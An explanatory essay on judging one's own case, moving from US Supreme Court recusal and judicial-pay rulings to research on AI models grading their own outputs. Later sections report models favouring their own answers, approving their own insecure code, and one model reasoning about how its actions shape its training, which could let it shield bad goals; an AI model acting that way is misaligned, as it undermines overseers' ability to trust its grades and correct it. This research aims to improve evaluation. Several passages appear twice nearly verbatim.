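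|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4.8% | 1 October 1976 | No |
| 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Yes |
| 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978 | Yes |
| 1979 | 12.9%, reduced to 5.5% | 12 October 1979 | No |

The rise for 1979 was so large because it included the one for 1978, which Congress had only postponed.

The closest question was about 1976, when the president signed the law on the day the rise began. The government argued that the law usually ignores fractions of a day, so the Court could treat the two events as simultaneous. The justices replied that the exact time mattered because constitutional rights were at stake. The rise had taken effect at the start of the day, before the president signed the law during business hours. The government also argued that Congress had treated judges no worse than other senior officials, but the Constitution does not protect those officials' pay.

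Over the four years in dispute, the justices denied themselves more pay than they awarded themselves. From March 1977 an associate justice earned $72,000 a year. On that salary, the ruling on 1979 was worth about $5,300 for the year, and the ruling on 1976 added less than $1,500 because it covered only five months. The rulings on 1977 and 1978 cost each associate justice about $5,100 and $4,000 respectively.

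This is evidence against simple greed, but only weak evidence that the stake had no effect. Judges who know that everyone is watching may lean against their own interest to look fair. The trial judge, with a smaller audience, had upheld the claims for all four years. Someone looking for bias in the Supreme Court's opinion might start with the ruling on 1976, where each side had a respectable argument and the justices chose the one that increased their pay.

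The sums were far larger than the $12 that disqualified the mayor of North College Hill, so the motive explanation cannot account for letting the justices sit. The blind-spot explanation can't either, since a judge may sincerely overestimate what judges deserve. Legitimacy is less of a problem because the losing side had agreed to let the justices sit, though its agreement meant little when it had no other court to choose.

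### Five justices are too few

In October 2026 the Supreme Court left a case, *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, unheard because it had too few impartial justices. The case was about "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)", a song that Cyril Vetter co-wrote in 1962. American law allows songwriters to take back the rights to their songs after several decades. As Hicks explains, the parties disputed whether Vetter could recover the rights for the whole world or only for the United States. Two lower courts, including the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, had ruled that he could recover them worldwide. BMG and other music publishers asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling.

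Four of the nine justices withdrew: Sonia Sotomayor, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson (Vladeck 2026, *Bonus 258*). The Court gave no reason, but all four have book deals with Penguin Random House. The German media company Bertelsmann owns both that publisher and BMG.

Federal law requires at least six justices for the Court to act, and only five remained. The U.S. Supreme Court's order of 19 October in *No. 25-1391* (2026) records that those five did not think the Court could hear the case in its next term either. The law then requires the Court to affirm the ruling below, with the same effect as an even split among the justices. Vetter therefore kept his victory, but the Supreme Court did not endorse the reasoning behind it. Law360's *4 Justices Sit Out Appeal, Leaving Copyright Ruling Intact* calls the Fifth Circuit's ruling far-reaching.

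At first it seems odd that the Court could decide the pay case, in which every justice had a stake, but not BMG's case, in which only four did. The main difference is what the litigants would have lost. Without the rule of necessity, the judges in Illinois could not have taken their claim to any court. BMG had already argued its case before two courts with no known conflict, and lost only the chance of a third hearing. The Supreme Court might have refused to hear the case anyway, and Vladeck says the order had the same practical effect as a refusal. The copyright question can also come back to the Court in a dispute between a songwriter and a publisher that Bertelsmann doesn't own, whereas judges will always have an interest in judges' pay.

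Still, the problem is likely to recur. In May 2025 five justices, including the same four, withdrew from *Baker v. Coates*, in which Bertelsmann was a defendant. Mealey's *Lack Of High Court Quorum Begets 2nd Circuit Copyright Order Affirmation* (2025) reports that this left in place a ruling against an author who had sued without a lawyer. Vladeck argues that one company is now effectively exempt from Supreme Court review in many kinds of case. The exemption can also hurt the company. It preserved a victory for Bertelsmann in 2025 but left a defeat for its subsidiary in place in 2026.

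Shares are easier to deal with because a justice can sell them. They led to 27 of the justices' 82 recusals in the Court's last term, according to a count that Hicks cites. Fix the Court has proposed holding back the justices' book earnings until they retire, so that they could hear cases involving their publishers. Hicks objects that the justices would still have a financial interest in one of the parties, and asks whether they should sign private book deals at all.

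### Vermeule's half-truth

Vermeule uses cases like the judges' pay dispute to attack the maxim. He calls it a half-truth because public institutions routinely break it. American legislators often draw their own electoral districts and set their own salaries. Each house of Congress judges disputes about its members' elections. Agencies rule on charges they have brought. Vermeule argues that someone who objects to one of these arrangements must show that a better one is available, not just quote the maxim.

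Sometimes no impartial judge is available. In 1816 the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could review state courts' rulings on federal law. Critics feared that federal judges would favour federal power, including their own. Justice Joseph Story answered that the final decision "must rest somewhere". If federal judges did not make it, state judges would, and they too would be ruling on their own jurisdiction.

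The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Vermeule quotes, made a similar point against people who use the maxim to defend judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws. They say that legislators should not judge their own powers. Waldron replied that unless appeals go on forever, someone's decision has to be final, and whoever makes it is ruling on whether their own view is acceptable. This is as true of a supreme court as of a parliament. Vermeule mostly agrees. He considers letting courts and legislators each interpret the constitution for themselves, with neither able to bind the other, but thinks this would only increase the number of institutions judging their own power.

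Waldron's argument about power is convincing, but it has less force against the rule as courts apply it to individual judges. Somebody had to make the final decision on whether Tumey was guilty, but it didn't have to be a man who earned $12 by convicting him. A court that reviews its own earlier reasoning is attached to that reasoning, which may well bias it. A payment that depends on the verdict is a different problem, and it is much easier to avoid than bias from a judge's existing opinions, since all judges have some.

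### What impartiality costs

Vermeule argues that even when an impartial judge is available, using one may cost too much. His simplest example is a local tennis tournament. The organisers hire referees for the last few matches, but in the early rounds the players call balls in or out on their own side of the net. A player who cheats can expect the opponent to do the same, which keeps most calls fair for a while. The calls get worse near the end of the match because there is less time to retaliate. Vermeule adds that even players who are trying to be fair see close calls in their own favour. The threat of retaliation does not prevent these honest mistakes.

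The other costs he describes are harder to measure:

- **Expertise.** The people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it. Medieval English juries came from the neighbourhood and might know the facts already, while modern courts turn away jurors who know too much about the case.
- **Independence.** At the constitutional convention of 1787, Madison thought it "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay. But if the states paid them, the states could control them, so the convention let Congress decide.
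- **Energy.** Vermeule means the willingness and ability of officials to act. The president can pardon traitors, although they may be the president's own allies. Hamilton defended this power because a quick offer of pardon might end a rebellion before Congress could even meet.

Vermeule concludes that designers should add safeguards against bias only until the next one would do more harm than good. He admits that nobody can calculate this point precisely, so designers have to make informed guesses.

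### Safeguards that leave the decision where it is

Replacing a biased judge is one remedy, but Vermeule points out that there are others, which he calls substitute protections. People who invoke the maxim tend to overlook them. A president who pardons fellow conspirators can still lose office, because the pardon power does not extend to impeachment. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which Madison proposed so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. Members of Congress set their own salaries, but under a 1992 constitutional amendment a change cannot take effect until after the next election.

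The threat of impeachment makes abuse less tempting, but it will not deter a president who sincerely thinks the pardons are right. The two-thirds rule can stop an unfair expulsion even if everyone in the majority is sincere, but only if enough other members disagree. The delay before a pay rise lets voters remove legislators who have overestimated their own worth, whether dishonestly or not. So if blind spots are the main worry, a safeguard that brings in other people's judgment should be more useful than one that only punishes abuse.

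Some delegates in 1787 thought publicity was enough to restrain Congress. One of them, Roger Sherman, expected legislators to set their pay too low. The pay rises that Congress cancelled in the 1970s, which would have gone to its own members too, suggest he had a point.

### Exceptions and their price

Vermeule anticipates the reply that every principle has exceptions. The ban on killing has some, such as self-defence, but they are few and well defined. He thinks the maxim is more like "a house that is made mostly of doors", or at best like the rule against lying, which people break for many different reasons.

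Vermeule also rejects trying to save the maxim by limiting it to judges who are parties to a case or have money at stake. He presumes that the fines in Dr Bonham's Case went to the college and not to the censors personally, so the narrower version would leave out much of the maxim's leading precedent. It would still have exceptions, too, because the judges who sued in the pay case represented a group that included the justices, who were therefore judging their own lawsuit.

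This is a strong argument against treating the maxim as absolute, as some judges and textbooks have done, but a weaker one for reducing it to a reminder that impartiality is sometimes good. In the courtroom, the exception for necessity is about as clear as self-defence, because it applies when nobody else can hear the case. Many of Vermeule's other examples come from legislatures and agencies, where the maxim was always partly a metaphor. Even there, the designers often added a safeguard when they let people judge themselves. Madison would have had no reason to ask for a two-thirds vote if self-judgment had not worried him. The exceptions mostly show what people were willing to give up for impartiality, and what safeguards they wanted when they went without it.

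In May 2017 President Donald Trump dismissed James Comey, the director of the FBI, who was investigating Trump's ties to Russia. Vermeule noted that an innocent president might also want to end an investigation that he knew to be unjustified. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017) replies that even an innocent president would be acting as judge in his own case. He might be deluding himself (the blind-spot explanation), the power would invite corruption (the motive explanation), and people not already convinced of his innocence would have no reason to believe in it (the legitimacy explanation).

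The post's author is "not persuaded by everything" in Vermeule's general theory but does not say which parts are wrong, and suspects that Vermeule would also condemn such a dismissal. The reply is therefore limited, but it shows that the maxim can still settle an argument when the person judging himself has no good claim to expertise or independence on the question and somebody else could easily carry on the investigation.

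### Looking for a better judge

The rule of necessity applies only while no better judge is available, so it gives lawmakers a reason to provide one. New York could have created a substitute for Kent. The Illinois court found a judge who had no claim to the first two pay rises, which reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. Probably no better judge could be found for the appeal, because any new federal judge would also draw a salary that the Constitution protects. The rule will therefore almost always apply in disputes about that protection.

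The copyright case is different because many federal judges have no contract with Penguin Random House. When too few justices can sit, federal law lets the chief justice send a case to a court of appeals, but only if it is a direct appeal from a trial court. BMG's case had already been through a court of appeals. Congress could extend the law so that a panel of judges from other appeals courts heard cases like this one. The panel's ruling might carry less authority than the Supreme Court's, but BMG and Vetter would have had a decision from judges with no book contracts at stake.

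Pombal and colleagues used two such tests. One contains 541 requests with instructions like "no commas", and the other consists of programming tasks, with 5,685 checks on the resulting programs. Twelve models produced the outputs and then judged, item by item, whether each one met the requirement.

For each judge, the researchers looked only at requirements that an output had failed. They divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming test, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio comes from a small number of mistakes, made mostly on its own programs.

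On the instruction test, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. A precise, objective marking scheme therefore doesn't guarantee fair marking, though it may leave less room for bias. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two whole answers.

Some of these mistakes can be explained without bias, since a model that fails a hard question may also be bad at marking it, whoever wrote the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that those answers were often better. Harmful preference, for wrong answers, persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

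Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for the difficulty of the question. They took questions that a judge model had got wrong and measured how likely it was to prefer its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference, because the question was equally hard for the judge both times.

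The researchers applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the bias disappeared or reversed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions a 33.5% chance of being the better ones, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Bias remained in other experiments, such as one on everyday requests in which Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points.

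Uncertainty cannot explain most of the results on the clinical questions. A judge that ranked eight answers by guessing would put its own at 4.5 on average. The two Qwen judges moved their own weak answers towards 4.5, so guessing might account for their bias. But the other six ranked their own answers about fourth or better on average, and always higher than the outside judges did.

### Models that mark themselves down

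Not every model favours its own answers. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and two other models scored the answers out of ten.

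## AI models that grade their own answers

The Supreme Court did not hear BMG's case because book contracts left too few justices eligible. Companies that test AI language models have no shortage of graders, since they could use people or any of dozens of models, but a model often grades its own answers.

Developers use model judges, AI language models that score or rank outputs, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers. They estimated human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

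Self-grading can happen almost by accident, when researchers choose a popular model to judge a test that it is also taking. It can also be deliberate. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, often review their own work before anyone else sees it. Some developers also train a model on its own verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that such a model may get better at meeting its own preferences without getting better at the task.

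Much of the research on this problem goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own writing and tended to favour it. Researchers call it self-preference when a model judge rates its own output higher than other judges rate the same output.

### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online medical service. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series.

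The same eight models then acted as judges. Each received all eight answers to a question in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how different judges ranked one answer:

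Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

Suppose the seven outside judges rank an answer 3, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.71. If the model that wrote the answer ranks it second, its Answer Rank Bias is 3.71 − 2, or +1.71, meaning that it ranked its own answer 1.71 places nearer the top than the other judges did on average. A negative figure would mean that it ranked its answer lower than they did. Because all the judges rank the same text, a model does not appear biased just because it writes good answers.

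All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The range ran from 0.32 to 2.94.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus outside score | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
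| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The two OpenAI models had the largest bias, and OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical AI testing.

The average of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far the judges moved their own answers up. When a judge moves its own answer up a place, another answer moves down, so the ranks answers get from other judges are all a little worse than impartial judges would have given. If all eight judges favored their own answers equally, a real shift of about 1.07 places would produce the measured 1.22.

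Hiding the models' names made little difference to the bias. When Ansari and colleagues labelled the answers to 200 of the questions with the models' names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The scoring criteria did not cause the bias either. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without criteria, the bias was 1.26 places, and only the smaller Qwen model no longer clearly favoured itself. The medical specialty had no clear effect.

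The bias was smaller in a second test, where the eight models played doctors talking to a simulated patient. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The study's main weakness is that doctors had not finished their own blind review of the answers. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol gives a new recommended dose that the other seven models lack. Sol will rank its own answer higher than they do, and the higher rank will be correct. If the dose is wrong, Sol will probably still rank its answer higher. Answer Rank Bias is the same in both cases, and only someone who knows the correct dose can tell them apart.

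### Why winning does not prove bias

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this does not show that it was the most biased judge, because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Its bias was 0.97 places in a ranking of eight. Each place is worth one-seventh of the comparisons, so the bias amounts to about 14 percentage points, and the other judges must have ranked the same answers above roughly 86% of their rivals.

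The same calculation gives a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their rivals, while the outside judges ranked them above slightly fewer than half. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2%, but the outside judges ranked them above only about 20%. Anyone who looked only at how often each model preferred its own answers would conclude that Opus was biased and Qwen was not, although their biases were fairly similar.

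Raw scores can also make a model look modest when it favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. Terra most likely gave everyone low marks. Ranks avoid this problem because strict and generous judges both have to put exactly one answer first.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

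The lack of a doctor's verdict matters less when a computer can check which judgments are right. Pombal and colleagues used two such tests. One contains 541 requests with instructions like "no commas", and the other requires computer programs and runs 5,685 checks on them. Twelve models produced the outputs and then judged, item by item, whether the outputs met the requirements.

For each judge, the researchers looked only at requirements that an output had failed. They divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming test, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio does not mean it was often wrong overall.

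On the instruction test, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. A precise, objective marking scheme therefore doesn't guarantee fair marking, though it may reduce bias. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two whole answers.

Some of these mistakes may reflect a lack of ability rather than bias, since a model that fails a hard question may also be bad at marking it, whoever wrote the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that those answers were often better. A harmful preference for their own wrong answers persisted, particularly on questions they had answered badly.

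Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for question difficulty. They took questions that a judge model had got wrong and measured how likely it was to prefer its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference, because the question was equally hard both times.

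The researchers applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the bias disappeared or reversed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions a 33.5% chance of being the better ones, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Gemma 2 9B, however, still favoured its own inferior answers to everyday requests by 22.9 percentage points.

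Uncertainty cannot explain most of the results on the clinical questions. A judge that ranked eight answers by guessing would place its own at 4.5 on average. The two Qwen judges moved their weak answers towards 4.5, so guessing might explain their bias. But the other six judges ranked their own answers about fourth or better on average, and always higher than the outside judges did.

### Models that mark themselves down

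Not every model favours itself. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests and two other models score the answers out of ten. They treated answers with scores within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. The choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.

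Some models judge more consistently than others, so the researchers also measured how often each model stuck to a given answer when neither was its own, and subtracted that rate as a baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese model, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 percentage points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral.

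A neutral result isn't always reassuring. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three, had hardly any stable preferences for a bias to affect. It picked its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, and was just as inconsistent about other models' answers.

The study also depends on whether the "equal" answers really were equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the models' scores on 79.8% of pairs. That is good agreement because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. But a model could still look harsh on its own answers because they were slightly worse than their scores suggested.

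Harshness also seems to depend on the task. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick was about a third more likely to pass its own failed programs than those of unrelated models, but 29% less likely to pass its own failures on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. GPT-5 favoured itself there too and overestimated its own result by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The largest distortion for any model was about 10 points, which could easily change the order of the leading models.

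### Preference for models of the same family

A developer who wants to avoid self-grading might use another model from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of freely downloadable models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 requests, making 9,312 comparisons in all. No judge saw an answer it had written.

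Comparing how often a judge supports its own family's answers with how often it supports other families' answers does not separate family bias from answer quality. Counting Opus's wins has the same flaw. Qwen appeared strongly biased by this comparison and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The results had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and compared the judges, much as Answer Rank Bias does. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. On this measure, all four families favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

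Judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers. Averaging the two verdicts removes the effect of order but can also hide some real preferences.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with pictures. Twelve models that handle both images and text captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored their own captions and one another's. All twelve favoured their own. Some related models also favoured each other, possibly because they shared components or had learned from overlapping data.

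In the clinical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't separately measure how judges ranked the other answer from their family.

### Reviewing code in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the judge and its output the same and changed only where the output appeared in the conversation.

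In an AI conversation, the user and the model take turns writing. A coding agent can rate its code in the same turn it writes it, or in a later turn when the user asks for a review. The user can also paste the code into a new conversation for review. Developers may prefer to ask for the review in the original conversation because this is simple and saves some computing costs.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

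The clearest evidence comes from attempts to fix real software problems, where automated tests show whether the code works. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working code from failing code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of working code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

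In a new conversation the score was 0.99, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a later turn, and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, when it rated the code in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing code, which a review is supposed to catch, than for working code.

The score stayed at 0.99 in both arrangements when the code came from another model. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed collection of other models' code will therefore see excellent results, and may then use it to review its own code without noticing the problem.

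In one experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it reviewed its own earlier work. Occasionally the same action got 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when it appeared as the model's own. The reverse happened five to ten times less often.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers said that the code was the model's own, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Whether the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn did affect the ratings.

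The experiments used short, simple tasks. Coding agents often work for hours, and Khullar and colleagues did not test whether the bias grows or fades over a long session.

### True and false labels

That result seems to conflict with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that labels alone could change a model's scores. To remove writing style from the comparison, the researchers gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 it rated most useful for a story. The models then scored one another's selections on seven-point scales for qualities such as originality and coherence.

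Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models chose better ingredients, and some judges gave higher scores overall. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, no self-preference remained.

The judges then saw selections described as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second.

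The effect was smaller in a second experiment, which used research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

The conflict with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They treated differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale as minor, and the effect of labels on the story ingredients was not much larger. Labels may also matter more for stories, which have no right answer, than for code with a visible security flaw. The clinical study used product names instead of the words "your own", and a model shown the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not identify that name as its own, which might explain why revealing the names did not increase the bias.

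### Familiar style, shared errors and commitment

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges favour familiar text. Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so a model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. When the researchers controlled for this, the judges' bias toward their own family shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias, since models from the same family may also share opinions and mistakes.

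The story experiment is ambiguous evidence for the familiarity explanation. Self-preference disappeared when there was no writing to recognise, as that explanation predicts, but Chae and colleagues count the result against it. They reason that a model's own choices should still have been the most familiar to it, because each model had characteristic tastes and a simple program could tell, about half the time, which of the ten had made a selection. The objection is reasonable, but a taste in story ingredients is probably a much weaker sign of authorship than a page of prose.

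Shared errors are another possible cause. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will give that dose in its answer and then mark the answer correct. A related model that learned from the same data may make the same mistake, which would also produce family preference. This explanation fits the finding that harmful self-preference is worst on questions the judge has answered badly.

Neither cause can explain self-attribution bias, because the model and the code were the same in every arrangement. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an output commits a model to it, and compare this with the business students who put more money into a division they had chosen to fund earlier. Commitment can't explain the clinical results, where each judge saw its own answer among seven others, with no sign of who had written it. There are probably at least two separate biases, and starting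 a new conversation helps with only one of them.

More reasoning has not reliably reduced either. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that judges were less biased when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for uncertainty, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit on the instruction test. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more had no consistent effect on its ratings of its own insecure code.

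Yang and colleagues got better results with a more structured procedure. They had the most biased judges compare the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and picked the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In the experiments on human blind spots, listing the weaknesses in one's own case also worked better than a warning.

### When the self-judge leaves the panel

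Researchers often use several judges so that no single judge's bias decides the result. Pombal and colleagues and Koyama and colleagues both found that panels reduced self-preference, though Pombal's group found that some remained. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model on the panel judges itself.

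Four models scored records of AI agents doing workplace tasks, from 0 for proper conduct to 5 for the worst misconduct. The panel judged an agent misaligned, meaning that it had deliberately broken ethical, legal or safety rules, if the median score was 3 or more. The four judges were also among the agents, so the researchers left out each judge's score for its own work. They then checked what difference this made.

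Leaving out each model's scores for its own runs changed six of 318 verdicts (1.9%), all from safe to misaligned, and did not change the ranking of the models. In one of the six, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each scored a GPT-5.5 run 0, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored it 3. The median of the four scores is 1.5, which counts as safe. Without GPT-5.5's own score, the median is 3.

The voting rule partly explains the direction of the changes, which Li and colleagues take as confirmation that models go easy on themselves. When four judges split evenly, the median usually falls below 3 and the agent passes. A lenient fourth vote can therefore turn a two-to-one finding of misconduct into a pass, while a harsh one can rarely do the opposite.

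The judges' individual scores are better evidence. GPT-5.5, Grok and Gemini found misconduct in their own work less often than the outside judges did, by 2.5, 3.8 and 5 percentage points. GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than the other judges about everyone else's work, so general leniency does not explain their results. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.7 and the outside judges both found no misconduct in Claude's work, so their agreement does not show whether Claude would overlook misconduct of its own.

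Even the lenient models rated most of their own misaligned runs as unethical. Grok did so for 46 of its 49. The lowest rate among the 11 models with any such runs was 14 out of 23, for a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b. The researchers asked each model for this judgment separately, after the task was over.

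## What each explanation implies for AI self-grading

Suppose a company asks a coding model to give each of 1,000 programs it wrote a mark out of ten. If the danger is temptation, the company needs to know whether the model has anything to gain from a high mark. A model with nothing to gain can still have blind spots and overlook its own mistakes. Even if every mark is right, customers may see no reason to believe the company, because its product marked its own work.

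### Whether a model has a stake in its grade

Mayor Pugh earned $12 from convicting Tumey. A model has no salary, and in many evaluations its score has no effect on it, because the company records the score in a report without changing the model.

The mark does make a difference when the company uses it in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each gets a score, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model writes a program, marks it, and receives that mark as the reward for both the writing and the marking. It gives half its programs a 9 and the other half a 5, roughly at random. Training strengthens whatever led to the 9s, including the habit of awarding 9s. The next version awards more of them, though its programs are no better.

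This can happen even if the model does not want a high mark. But the arrangement rewards one verdict over the other, so it is the closest AI equivalent of Pugh's fee. The company can remove the reward by using a frozen copy as the marker, which training does not change and so cannot reward for generous marks. The model in training will still drift towards whatever the copy marks highly.

A model might also act on a stake deliberately, if it worked out that its present behaviour would affect its training. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe such reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading records of routine tests, they found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account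 when deciding what to do.

Højmark and Newman had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training. The model seemed to think its developer wanted the goals it was protecting. The researchers worry that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well until training was over. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards.

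Reasoning like this could distort a grade. Suppose a model in training has to grade an answer it believes is wrong, but expects a reward for passing it. It might pass the answer, reasoning that a low reward for an honest grade would make later versions less honest. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find models reasoning about their own training to disclose it publicly. They also want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

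The GLM-5.3 examples do not show a model raising its own marks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes knowing what an action will lead to from giving that knowledge any weight when acting. The self-grading experiments fit temptation rather badly. Several models marked themselves down, and telling a model that it had written some code made little difference to its ratings, though a tempted judge would want that information. The company selling the model has a much more obvious stake in the result than the model does.

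If motive is the only problem, self-grading is acceptable when nothing depends on the mark. Telling the model that nothing depends on it is a poor safeguard. OpenAI found that a model could correctly recognise a safety test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewarded. In some scenarios, its researchers also found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. Spot checks with a penalty for inflated marks should work better, provided the model cannot tell which marks will be checked.

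A frozen copy of a model is a good judge of the model's work only if the model's stake in the grade was its own reward. If the model grades generously to protect its goals, a copy with the same goals has the same reason to do so. Lord Hoffmann likewise had no money at stake in Pinochet's case, but he shared a cause with one of the parties.

### How different another judge must be

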